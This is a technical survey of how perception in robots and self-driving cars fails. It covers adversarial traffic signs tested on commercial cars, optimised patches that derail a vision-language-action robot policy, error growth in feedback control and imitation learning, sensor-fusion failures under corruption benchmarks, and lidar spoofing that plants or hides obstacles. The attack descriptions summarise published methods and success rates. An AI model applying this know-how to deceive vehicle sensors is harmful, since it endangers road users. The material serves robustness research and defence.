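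### Traffic signs and commercial cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition on the road. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined how general such results are in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tried to make stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs undetectable to four recent car models from popular US brands.

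Car makers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed their patterns on two *surrogate models*, public detectors that stand in for the real one. They used RP2, SIB and FTE again. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, so they tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, three times each.

The attack hid the stop sign every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving the same car model, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the 51.6% average that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar models.

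One likely reason is that many cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still responded to the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas an attacker who plants a false sign needs to succeed only once. If there are $m$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, independently, then

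$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{plant}) = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

For $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the probabilities are about 3% and 97%.

Applying a version of this formula to success rates measured at different distances changes the picture of the earlier attacks considerably, even when the attacker knows the detector:

| Attack | Average success in hiding a stop sign, per frame | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
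|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

These estimates are probably somewhat low, because a pattern that works at one distance is likely to work a few metres further on, and the formula does not account for this.

Memory of signs also can't explain every failed attack. The only car model without it resisted all six attacks on it, while the model that two attacks fooled has it. The test conditions may have contributed to the failures. The cars drove at 5 mph for safety, so each had more than 20 seconds to detect a sign over the last 50 m. At 25 mph, it would have had less than five seconds.

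If memory does matter, planting a false sign should be much easier than hiding a real one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this prediction. They used an image generator to make patterns that resemble logos or street art but that software classifies as traffic signs. Only 21% of survey participants took such a pattern for the real sign. Two commercial cars displayed the false sign in 97% of drives, with ten drives for each scenario.

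The comparison with hiding is imperfect because Ma and colleagues also had a better method for making patterns. Their road test counted as a success if a sign appeared on the car's display, and it did not show that the cars braked. They tested braking in simulation, where a car stopped needlessly in all ten runs with the new pattern and in none with three older ones. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognised the new pattern from up to 30 m away, but one of the older patterns only from about 15 m, which Ma and colleagues consider too late to influence the car's decision.

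### What does carry over

Gradient search also works on robots. An attacker can replace the classification loss with another quantity, such as the error in a steering command, and follow that quantity's gradient instead. In *Off the Rails*, the search made a difference: an optimised patch succeeded against all four planners on one recorded drive, while a random pattern did not change their collision rates.

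Over the full set of drives, one of the four planners was much less sensitive to the patch, with a collision rate of at most 3.7%. Direct changes to its camera images still degraded its performance substantially. *Off the Rails* attributes the patch's weak effect to the limits on a single printed pattern that has to work everywhere, rather than to general robustness in the planner.

Patterns also *transfer*, meaning that a pattern designed on one model can fool another, but how often this works varies widely. When Ma and colleagues tested an older SIB pattern, it fooled its target detector 98.6% of the time and most other detectors less than 5% of the time. Their own patterns fooled eight detectors an average of 82.7% of the time.

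An attack's transfer rate between public models is a poor predictor of whether it will work on commercial cars. RP2's designers had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%, yet one of its patterns hid the stop sign from a commercial car in all three runs. FTE had a reported rate of 89.8% but failed against all four cars that Wang, Xie and their co-authors tested.

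## How does a small error grow once the robot acts on it?

In a closed loop, a sensing error's effect on the robot's position may shrink or grow with each step, depending on how strongly the robot reacts, how the error changes as the robot moves, and how old the measurement is. A model that describes the robot's position with a single number is enough to show how all three factors matter.

### Two controllers for one drone

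Suppose a drone should fly along a straight line. Let $x_t$ be its distance from the line in metres at step $t$, positive on the right and negative on the left. A simple model of its motion is

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the steering command, $a$ describes what happens to the deviation without any steering, and $b$ is the effect of a command. The drone measures $x_t$ with a sensing error $e_t$ and steers against the measured deviation with strength $k$:

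$$u_t = -k\,(x_t + e_t).$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$x_{t+1} = (a - bk)\,x_t - bk\,e_t.$$

At each step the old deviation shrinks, provided that $|a-bk|$ is below 1, and the sensing error adds a new deviation of size $|bk\,e_t|$. If no error is larger than $E$, the worst case is a sum of these additions, each of which has been shrinking since it arose:

$$|bk|E\left(1 + |a-bk| + |a-bk|^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{|bk|\,E}{1-|a-bk|}.$$

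Once the effect of the starting position has died away, the drone cannot be further from the line than this.

Suppose $a = 1.1$, so that an uncorrected deviation grows by 10% per step, with $b = 1$ and $E = 0.1$ m. A firm controller with $k = 0.6$ halves the old deviation at each step, and its lasting deviation is at most $0.06/0.5 = 0.12$ m. For a gentle controller with $k = 0.15$, the limit is $0.015/0.05 = 0.30$ m. The gentle controller reacts a quarter as much to each wrong measurement, but it removes only 5% of the old deviation per step, so the effects of past errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.1 m, for instance from a camera that has slipped in its mount, brings the deviation to the limit with either controller.

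An even firmer controller isn't necessarily better. With $k = 2$ the drone overshoots the line at every step, and errors that alternate in sign can push the drone 2 m away from it. No value of $k$ guarantees a deviation below 0.11 m in this example, so the worst-case deviation is always larger than the worst sensing error.

The gentle controller does better when the errors are random. Errors that are independent from step to step and average zero partly cancel. If their standard deviation is 0.1 m, the drone's deviation has a standard deviation of about 0.07 m with the firm controller and 0.05 m with the gentle one. An engineer who tuned the drone on random noise alone would choose the gentle controller, which is the worse of the two if the camera slips.

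### When the error depends on the robot's position

Learned perception often produces errors that vary systematically with the robot's state. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) contrasts the "wildly biased, state-dependent errors" of vision modules with the sensor noise described in control textbooks.

The method in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* therefore uses each reading to estimate a set of states that probably includes the true one, and designs the controller for the whole set.

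Suppose the drone's network saw few training images from far off the line and reports only 30% of the true deviation. The sensing error is then $e_t = c\,x_t$ with $c = -0.7$, and the equation of motion becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \big(a - bk(1+c)\big)\,x_t.$$

With the firm controller, the factor in front of $x_t$ is $1.1 - 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.92$, so the drone still returns to the line, but more slowly. With the gentle controller, the factor is $1.1 - 0.15 \times 0.3 = 1.055$, so the deviation now doubles about every 13 steps and grows from 1 cm to 1 m in about 86 steps.

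A test on recorded flights could easily miss this. If the drone stayed within 1 cm of the line during those flights, the network's error never exceeded 7 mm, far below the 10 cm that both controllers could withstand in the first example. A small average error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) instead bounds the error at every point, which is much harder because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension of the problem. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) shows that if the loop is insensitive enough to perception errors, the robot can stay near its training data, where those errors remain bounded.

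Control engineers call a system *input-to-state stable* if the effect of its starting position dies away and a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation, as in the first example. Both controllers meet this definition when the sensing error is an outside disturbance. But an error that depends on the drone's position is not an outside disturbance, because the deviation causes the error, which causes more deviation.

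The *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames proved in 1966, deals with such circles. Its idea is to multiply the amplifications around the loop. The firm controller turns a sensing error into a deviation at most 1.2 times as large, and the gentle one into a deviation at most 3 times as large. The network turns a deviation into an error 0.7 times as large. The products are

$$1.2 \times 0.7 = 0.84 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3 \times 0.7 = 2.1.$$

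A product below 1 guarantees stability because the disturbance shrinks on every trip around the loop. If the product is above 1, the loop may or may not be stable. For example, if the network exaggerated the deviation by 70% instead of understating it, the gentle controller's product would still be 2.1, but its factor would be 0.845, so the drone would return to the line. The theorem does not depend on the sign of the error, which makes it cautious but also useful when the sign is unknown.

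### Old measurements

Cameras and networks take time, so a robot steers by a measurement of where it was. If the measurement is $d$ steps old and otherwise perfect, the drone follows

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t - bk\,x_{t-d}.$$

With a delay of two steps, the firm controller makes the drone swing from side to side, and the swings grow by about 0.4% per step. With a delay of three steps, they grow by about 8% per step. The drone is already on its way back to the line when the correction for its old position arrives and pushes it across. The gentle controller stays stable with either delay.

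The firm controller thus copes better than the gentle one when the network understates the deviation, but worse when there is a delay. A larger network may understate the deviation less but increase the delay if it takes longer to process each image.

### Copying an expert

In the drone example, an engineer chose $k$, but many robots learn their policy by imitation. In the simplest version, *behaviour cloning*, an expert (a human or a planning program) performs the task, and a network learns to predict the expert's action from each observation. Training treats the observations as independent examples, but they are no longer independent once the network controls the robot.

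Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can matter. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations from the expert's own runs, and the task has $T$ steps. A first mistake at step $t$ may take the robot somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. The expected number of mistakes is then at most about

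$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,T^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, a classifier would make 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 independent images. For the robot, the worst-case bound $\varepsilon T^2$ is 10. A policy that returns to its course by itself will do far better. But errors do grow quadratically in some problems, so a tighter proof could not remove the $T^2$ in general.

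*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) demonstrated the problem in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A policy steered the kart from small images five times a second. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and rarely included a recovery from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the training data contained no example of getting past an obstacle at close range.

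Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. The expert performs the task, and the first policy learns from the recording.
2. That policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation.
3. The new examples join the old ones, a new policy learns from all of them, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

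On the floating track, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

DAgger's guarantee depends on a quantity $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost compared with the expert is then roughly at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N,$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any available policy could achieve on the situations collected. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic growth returns. Somebody must also be able to answer for every situation the learner gets into, and on a real vehicle an early, bad policy has to drive before anyone can collect its mistakes.

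DAgger prepares a policy for situations that its own errors create, but only under the conditions present during training. If the drone gathers all its data in sunshine, the expert can show it how to return to the line, but it will still be unprepared for fog.

### Why steering is harder to copy than button presses

A policy playing Mario can press exactly the same buttons as the expert, since there are only four, but a learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly because angles are continuous. If every inexact action counts as a mistake, $\varepsilon$ is practically 1 and the quadratic bound is useless, even for a policy whose angles are all nearly right.

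Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured the size of the errors. They proved that these can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem easy to control. Their definition of an easy system is a strict relative of input-to-state stability. It compares two runs, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and commands $u_t$ and $u'_t$, and requires that

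$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{s=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-s}\,\|u_s-u'_s\|, \qquad C \ge 1,\; 0<\rho<1.$$

The system is built so that the effect of any difference in starting state or commands fades exponentially, both on its own and under the expert's control. Even so, for any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy without memory, there is a case in which the policy's error in operation is at least proportional to $1.05^H$ times the best achievable error on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $1.05^{100}$ is about 130. The result also covers policies that add random noise, as long as the noise does not depend on the state.

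The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. The demonstrations show how the expert acts when the state varies in one direction, but not when it varies in another. Suppose a learner copies the expert in the demonstrated direction and responds to a deviation $z$ in the other direction with a command $g\,z$. In one version of the construction, each step then multiplies $z$ by $1.4 + g$ in the first system and by $-0.9 + g$ in the second. The deviation shrinks in the first system only if $g$ is between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$, and in the second only if $g$ is between $-0.1$ and $1.9$, so no $g$ works for both. With the best compromise, $g = -0.25$, the deviation grows by 15% per step in both systems.

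A learner that always sent a zero command would keep both systems stable, but it would not be imitating the expert. In a simulation of the construction, zero commands and random commands produced smaller errors over time than any of the learned policies. During training, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell while its error in operation rose, so an engineer who watched only the held-out error would have thought training was going well.

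Simchowitz and colleagues built this system to be difficult, and the theorem does not imply that every cloned robot behaves this way. It also has exceptions that resemble what roboticists already do. These include *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs a sequence of actions and the robot carries them out before consulting the policy again; diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random start; and expert data that spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system is unstable without control, however, a different construction makes the error grow at least as fast as $2^H$, again up to a ceiling, and no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs can avoid this.

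Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved when two of these practices work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Action chunking keeps errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without the policy's feedback and the chunks are long enough. Many robot arms nearly meet the first condition, because the policy only sets a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. For less stable systems, the researchers add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations. The recordings then show the expert correcting small deviations, so no one has to label the learner's own mistakes, which DAgger requires. On a simulated running robot, this method did about as well as more elaborate iterative ones.

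In these systems, a robot does better by looking less often because its learned reaction to each new observation amplifies the error, and a chunk interrupts that reaction. However, the robot cannot respond to anything new until the chunk ends. If a bad image arrives just as the policy chooses its next chunk, the robot may carry out the whole faulty sequence.

### Two seconds with a patch in view

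In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage remains after a misleading image is gone. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a *vision-language-action model*, which is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It controls a simulated arm at 20 steps per second in chunks of eight steps, so five chunks last two seconds. The tasks came from LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal, which each contain ten manipulation tasks.

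The attack placed an optimised patch, covering about 5% of the image, in the images from both the overview camera and the wrist camera. With the patch present throughout, success fell from 91% to 9% on LIBERO-Long and from 94% to 20% on LIBERO-Goal. With a random patch of the same size, success was 80% and 95%, respectively.

Those figures combine the effects of seeing the patch and of having already moved to a bad position. To separate them, Wu and colleagues saved the simulation at the end of a chunk, deleted the patch, and let the unchanged policy continue on clean images within the remaining steps. They counted time from when the patch began to change the policy's actions clearly more than a random patch usually did, in two successive chunks. On LIBERO-Long, this typically happened about three seconds into a task.

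Restoring the simulation exactly required more than the standard saved state, which omitted the gripper's internal command, the latest observation, and some details of the scene's layout and appearance. The missing gripper command alone could change the first action after a restart, which would have made restart errors hard to distinguish from the effect of the attack.

A low success rate after the patch was removed could have ordinary causes, so the experiment included four comparisons. All four resumed at the same moment with the same number of steps left.

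- In the *clean* runs there was no patch at any time. These runs always succeeded in the episodes included, which shows that enough time remained.
- The *random patch* covered the same part of the image, to test whether the obstruction alone was responsible.
- The *deviation-matched* runs had no patch. The researchers added an error to the robot's actions that was as large as the one the adversarial patch had caused at that point, but in a new random direction for each chunk.
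- The *fixed-direction* runs used errors of the same size but kept one random direction for the whole episode, in case steady errors did more harm than errors that partly cancel.

The success rates on LIBERO-Long after the disturbance ended were as follows.

| Disturbance ended | Adversarial patch | Fixed-direction error | Deviation-matched error | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
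| One chunk later | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Two chunks later | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| Five chunks later | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |

After five chunks, the gap between the adversarial patch and the fixed-direction error was 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3, 69 episodes). The gap appeared in all ten tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, the patch did little lasting damage at first, but after five chunks only 39.3% of episodes were recoverable, compared with 85.4% for the fixed-direction error.

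"Recoverable" here means that the policy finished the task in the time left. No object left the workspace, and every failed run ran out of steps, so some of these robots might have succeeded with more time. On LIBERO-Long, the arm under attack also touched its surroundings for 8.9 steps on average, compared with 0.5 in the clean runs.

Wu and colleagues did not identify why the patch does more harm than equally large errors, but the drone example suggests a possible reason. The errors in the two action controls had random directions that did not depend on what the robot was doing, much like the bounded error $e_t$. The patch acts through the policy's own processing of the scene, so its error can change with the robot's position and may repeatedly oppose the correction that the policy would otherwise make, as in the case $e_t = c\,x_t$. Such an error can do far more harm than an equally large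 one in a random direction. Testing this explanation would require comparing the patch's errors with the corrections they displaced, which the experiment did not do.

The same pattern appeared in the original OpenVLA, which chooses its actions one at a time. After the equivalent of five chunks, 3.0% of its episodes were recoverable with the adversarial patch and 42.4% with the random one. This comparison covered only 33 episodes and did not control for the size or direction of the action errors. The two models also share most of their network, so their results are not independent evidence.

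Wu and colleagues then trained a *recovery adapter*, a small set of extra weights for the policy. They collected situations from attacked runs in which the policy would succeed if the patch disappeared but fail if it stayed. The adapter learned to produce, with the patch in view, the actions that the original policy would have chosen without it. They tested the adapter on a patch that was not used in training and that remained visible.

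On LIBERO-Long, success was 7.7% without the adapter. It rose to 47.4% when the researchers activated the adapter one chunk after onset, but only to 20.5% when they waited five chunks. On LIBERO-Goal, the adapter raised success from 21.4% to 88.1% when activated after one chunk, but only to 39.3% after five. Performance on clean images did not noticeably drop.

The special training situations may not have been necessary. Ordinary fine-tuning on expert images with patches pasted in reached 48.7% after one chunk on LIBERO-Long and 21.8% after five, about the same as the adapter. The delay mattered much more than the choice between these methods. Each LIBERO-Long run had only 26 episodes, though, and the researchers included only situations from which the original policy could still recover on clean images.

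The researchers worked only in simulation and tested one type of patch, which they inserted digitally at a fixed position in the image. A printed patch would have to keep working as the wrist camera moved. The researchers also decided in advance when the adapter would take over. A real robot would first have to detect the attack, and the detection time would count towards the delay.

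## How does the perception of self-driving vehicles fail?

A self-driving car has to work out what objects are around it, how far away they are and where they are going. Many cars combine cameras, lidar and radar because conditions that impair one sensor often don't affect another. But a second sensor sometimes makes the results worse, depending on how the car's software combines the data.

### What each sensor measures

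A camera records how much light arrives from each direction, which is enough to read a traffic light but does not measure distance directly. Low sun can drive part of the image to its maximum brightness, and no processing can recover what was behind the glare. In the dark, little light reaches each pixel, so random noise makes up more of the signal. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

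Lidar supplies its own light, sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. An echo that arrives after a time $t$ comes from a distance $r = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, so a delay of 200 nanoseconds corresponds to 30 m. The result is a *point cloud*, a set of measured positions in space.

Darkness hardly affects lidar, but fog does. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, a suite of tests for lidar software, simulated fog with a physical model. If a solid object would return an echo of strength $i$ in clear air, its echo in fog is

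$$i_{\text{hard}} = i\,e^{-2\alpha r},$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which the fog weakens the light, and the 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog twice. With $\alpha = 0.03$ per metre, roughly a visibility of 100 m, an object 10 m away returns 55% of its normal echo and one 50 m away returns 5%. The droplets also scatter some light straight back, which is called *backscatter*. If that echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar registers a point in mid-air and loses the point on the object.

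Other lidar failures also have simple causes. A wet road reflects pulses away like a mirror, so the ground disappears from the point cloud. Dark cars return weak echoes. Dust and insects on the sensor's cover block beams until somebody cleans it. Pulses from another vehicle's lidar produce scattered false points (*crosstalk*).

Radar uses radio waves, which lose little strength in fog or darkness, and it measures speed as well as distance. But it measures direction much more coarsely than lidar and returns few points. Metal surfaces such as guard rails can also reflect the signal along an indirect path, making an object appear where there is none. Software therefore filters radar data heavily, which risks discarding real obstacles along with false ones.

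### From measurements to boxes

A *3D object detector* turns the sensor data into a list of boxes. Each box has a category (such as car or pedestrian), a position, a size, a heading and a confidence score.

*Fusion* means combining several sensors, and *DepthVision* (2025) distinguishes three levels of it. At the data level, software might attach the colour of the matching pixel to each lidar point. At the feature level, a separate network processes each sensor's data, and another network combines their intermediate results, often on a grid that represents the scene from above. At the decision level, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the boxes that the detectors draw around objects.

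Combining camera pixels with lidar points requires knowing exactly how the sensors are mounted relative to each other, and bumps in the road can shift them. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team behind one driving dataset had to recalibrate its sensors almost every day. The sensors must also be synchronised. If two cars drive towards each other, each at 15 metres per second, a lidar scan that is 50 milliseconds old places the oncoming car 1.5 metres from its position in the current camera image.

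A self-driving car moves during a lidar scan, so the software shifts each point to where it would have been if the car had stood still. This *motion compensation* relies on the car's estimate of its own movement. An error in that estimate distorts the point cloud even if every echo was correct.

### How corruption benchmarks work

Recordings of rare conditions such as snow are scarce, and they usually come from different cities and vehicles than ordinary recordings, so a detector may do poorly on them because of the city rather than the snow. Researchers therefore use formulas to degrade ordinary recordings, then run the same detector on the original and degraded versions.

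Dong and colleagues defined 27 corruptions with five levels of severity each and applied them to three driving datasets. They scored detectors by *average precision* (AP), which is high when a detector finds most objects and raises few false alarms. If $C$ is the set of corruptions and $\text{AP}_{c,s}$ the score under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$\text{AP}_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{AP}_{c,s}, \qquad \text{RCE} = \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}-\text{AP}_{\text{cor}}}{\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

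RCE, the relative corruption error, is the share of the clean score that the detector loses.

Robo3D covers eight lidar corruptions at three severities. It measures each model's errors relative to those of a reference model and, separately, how much of its clean-data accuracy the model keeps under corruption. Improvements on clean data did not always lead to improvements on corrupted data. On one dataset, three recent models for labelling lidar points made 6% to 10% more errors under corruption than the older reference model. RoboBEV, also from 2023, applied the same approach to models that build an overhead view from camera images.

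These are some of the scores Dong and colleagues reported on the nuScenes dataset, averaged over the object categories and the five severity levels. A dash means the corruption does not apply.

| Corruption | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) | TransFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 63.3 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
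| Random noise in the images | 15.0 | – | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Lidar partly blocked | – | 20.8 | 27.2 | 24.6 |
| Faulty motion compensation | – | 11.0 | 27.6 | 9.0 |
| One sensor's data delayed | – | – | 49.0 | 43.7 |

Snow and image noise impaired the camera detector most. A blocked field of view and faulty motion compensation impaired the detectors with lidar far more than any weather did.

This ranking does not hold everywhere. On the KITTI dataset, snow reduced the best lidar detector's score for cars from 84.4 to 52.4. Dong and colleagues suspect that detectors trained on nuScenes cope better with bad weather because that dataset includes rain. Disturbed calibration lowered one fusion detector's score on KITTI from 85.9 to 43.0, but lowered BEVFusion's score on nuScenes by less than 0.1 points. Researchers also choose the severity levels, so "level 3" snow is not necessarily as bad or as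 common as "level 3" noise. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that benchmarks differ in their corruption recipes, severities and scoring, so it bases its claims only on its own runs of the detectors.

### Does a second sensor help?

Detectors that combine cameras and lidar cope better with damaged sensor data on average. On nuScenes, BEVFusion, which uses both, lost 11% of its clean score, compared with 16% for CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, and 45% for BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. But many of the tests damaged only one sensor's data, which favours a detector that has two.

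Fusion can fail even when only one sensor's data is distorted. The test of motion compensation distorted the lidar points but left the images unchanged. On clean images, two camera-only detectors scored 34.7 and 41.7. The three fusion detectors, given equally clean images plus the distorted lidar data, scored between 9.0 and 31.9. They would apparently have done better without lidar. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes the same failure in the related task of labeling every part of a scene, where sensor faults and calibration drift lowered leading methods' scores by 5 to 16 percentage points.

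A missing sensor can do less harm than one that returns distorted data. *MambaFusion* (2026) trained a fusion detector while randomly removing sensors, and the detector kept 67% of its average precision without lidar and 85% without cameras. TransFusion kept 14% of its score when the lidar points were present but distorted. The comparison is loose because the two detectors differ in more than their training. A plausible reason for the gap is that an empty input is easy to recognise, whereas displaced points look like any others.

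A detector that combines several sensors inherits the weaknesses of any sensor that dominates. Image noise lowered the score of one such detector, TransFusion, by only 2.5%, but lowered that of another, FUTR3D, by 12.9%. With faulty motion compensation, FUTR3D did better, scoring 31.9 to TransFusion's 9.0. In the systems that *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested, the camera dominated. Disturbing the images substantially degraded detection, but attacks on the radar generally did less damage because the software had already filtered its sparse data and given it less weight. A radar with so little influence is unlikely to compensate when the camera fails.

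Fusion also loses its advantage when both sensors degrade together, as they do in bad weather. In simulated fog on KITTI, the lidar-only detector PV-RCNN scored 79.5 and the fusion detector Focals Conv scored 44.6, although Focals Conv was slightly better in clear conditions. Their different designs may explain part of the gap.

One remedy is to weight each sensor by its current reliability. *SARFusion* (2026) notes that a single weight per sensor is too coarse, because weather often affects the whole scene while distance or an obstruction may affect a single object. The software also has to estimate the reliability correctly. *DRIVE-C* (2026) tested a network that estimates how degraded a camera image is. Its estimates correlated well with the true values for underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73), but poorly for snow (0.29), and they were useless for sensor noise (−0.16). Snow and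 noise hurt the camera detector most in the table above.

### Tests of complete driving systems

As with the stop signs, a missed detection does not always cause a crash, so researchers also let the driving software control a simulated car. The usual *driving score* multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. In Bench2Drive, a widely used set of simulated routes, the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). A car that hits another vehicle but finishes the route therefore scores 60, the same as a car that stops safely after 60% of the route.

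*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of fusing camera and lidar data on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km. Each route had a randomly chosen fault, such as mud on the lens, darkness or a blocked wedge of the lidar's view, which lasted the whole drive. The driving scores were as follows.

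| Damaged sensor | That sensor alone | Both, equal weights | TransFuser | Weights by estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.4 | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| Lidar | 16.8 | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | – | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

Adding an intact sensor to a damaged one brought no benefit when the two were weighted equally. TransFuser, an established system whose network learns how to combine the two sensors, did about twice as well. Each score varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, so small differences mean little. The comparison includes no drives with both sensors intact, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much the damage lowered each one's score.

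The best results came from the researchers' own method, which estimates how reliable each region of the sensor data is and suppresses the unreliable regions before the planner uses them. They trained it on the same kinds of fault that appeared in the test, although the test used new routes and some new severities. Other kinds of fault could be harder for it to handle.

Darkness, motion blur and noise across the whole lidar scan tended to send TransFuser off the road, whereas local obstructions led to collisions. In one run at night, TransFuser's image processing labelled gravel beside the road as drivable, and the car left the road at a bend even though its lidar was working.

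*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead let the driving model adjust itself to the degraded data while in use. This raised the driving scores of all five models tested under heavy image noise. The test had only ten routes. Where several configurations were available, the published score is from the best one, which probably exaggerates the benefit.

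*PriorEye* (2026) gives the car stored images of the places it drives through. Dirt on the car's lens cannot affect these images, but they can still be faulty. When the researchers corrupted them, one variant lost 19.6% of its performance and the full design lost 6.8%.

Closed-loop scores can also mislead. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's measure of passenger comfort had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still, so a car that stopped at the first sign of fog would have scored very well on comfort.

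### Models that answer without the image

Some developers use *vision-language models*, which take images and text and answer in text, to interpret traffic scenes or explain a car's decisions. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 such models with a benchmark called DriveBench. It contains questions such as whether a particular vehicle is turning, and versions of the accompanying images corrupted in 15 ways.

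Most models' scores hardly changed when the images were corrupted. People did clearly worse, and their score on questions about what the car itself would do next fell from 69.5 to 54.1. On multiple-choice questions about the scene, where guessing would be right about a third of the time, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0% with the images and 59.5% when they were replaced with black ones, so the models' stable scores may not mean that they are more robust than people.

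The models could often guess the answer from the question, because it named the camera and the object's position in the image, and because vehicles usually go straight ahead. DriveBench draws its questions from a dataset in which "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own behaviour, although Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for their test.

Three models did get much worse without images. The larger Qwen2-VL, for example, fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. Such a fall is a better sign than GPT-4o's steady score because it shows that the model had been using the images. For the same reason, a lower score was arguably an improvement when the question mentioned the corruption. GPT-4o's accuracy then fell for 14 of the 15 corruptions, and some models replied that they could not tell what the object was doing, which they rarely did otherwise.

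These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but testing with black images is just as useful for newer models. Later benchmarks use real bad weather. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one based on winter driving videos and another that combines camera, lidar and radar data from fog, rain, snow and low light.

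### False and missing lidar points

A basic lidar cannot distinguish its own echo from similar light sent by another source at the right moment. An attacker with a laser may be able to create false points in the lidar's data or hide real ones. False points in the shape of a car can make a detector report a car on an empty road, and the vehicle may brake. If the points on a pedestrian disappear, a detector that relies on lidar may miss the person.

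The early results came from older sensors. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), researchers could reliably add up to 200 false points to the scan of one lidar model. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an attack that created a false obstacle 2 to 8 m in front of a car running Baidu's Apollo software. It also describes a specially shaped object that hid the car carrying it from lidar detection 80% of the time. The object needed no laser because it exploited the detector's learned response to an unfamiliar shape.

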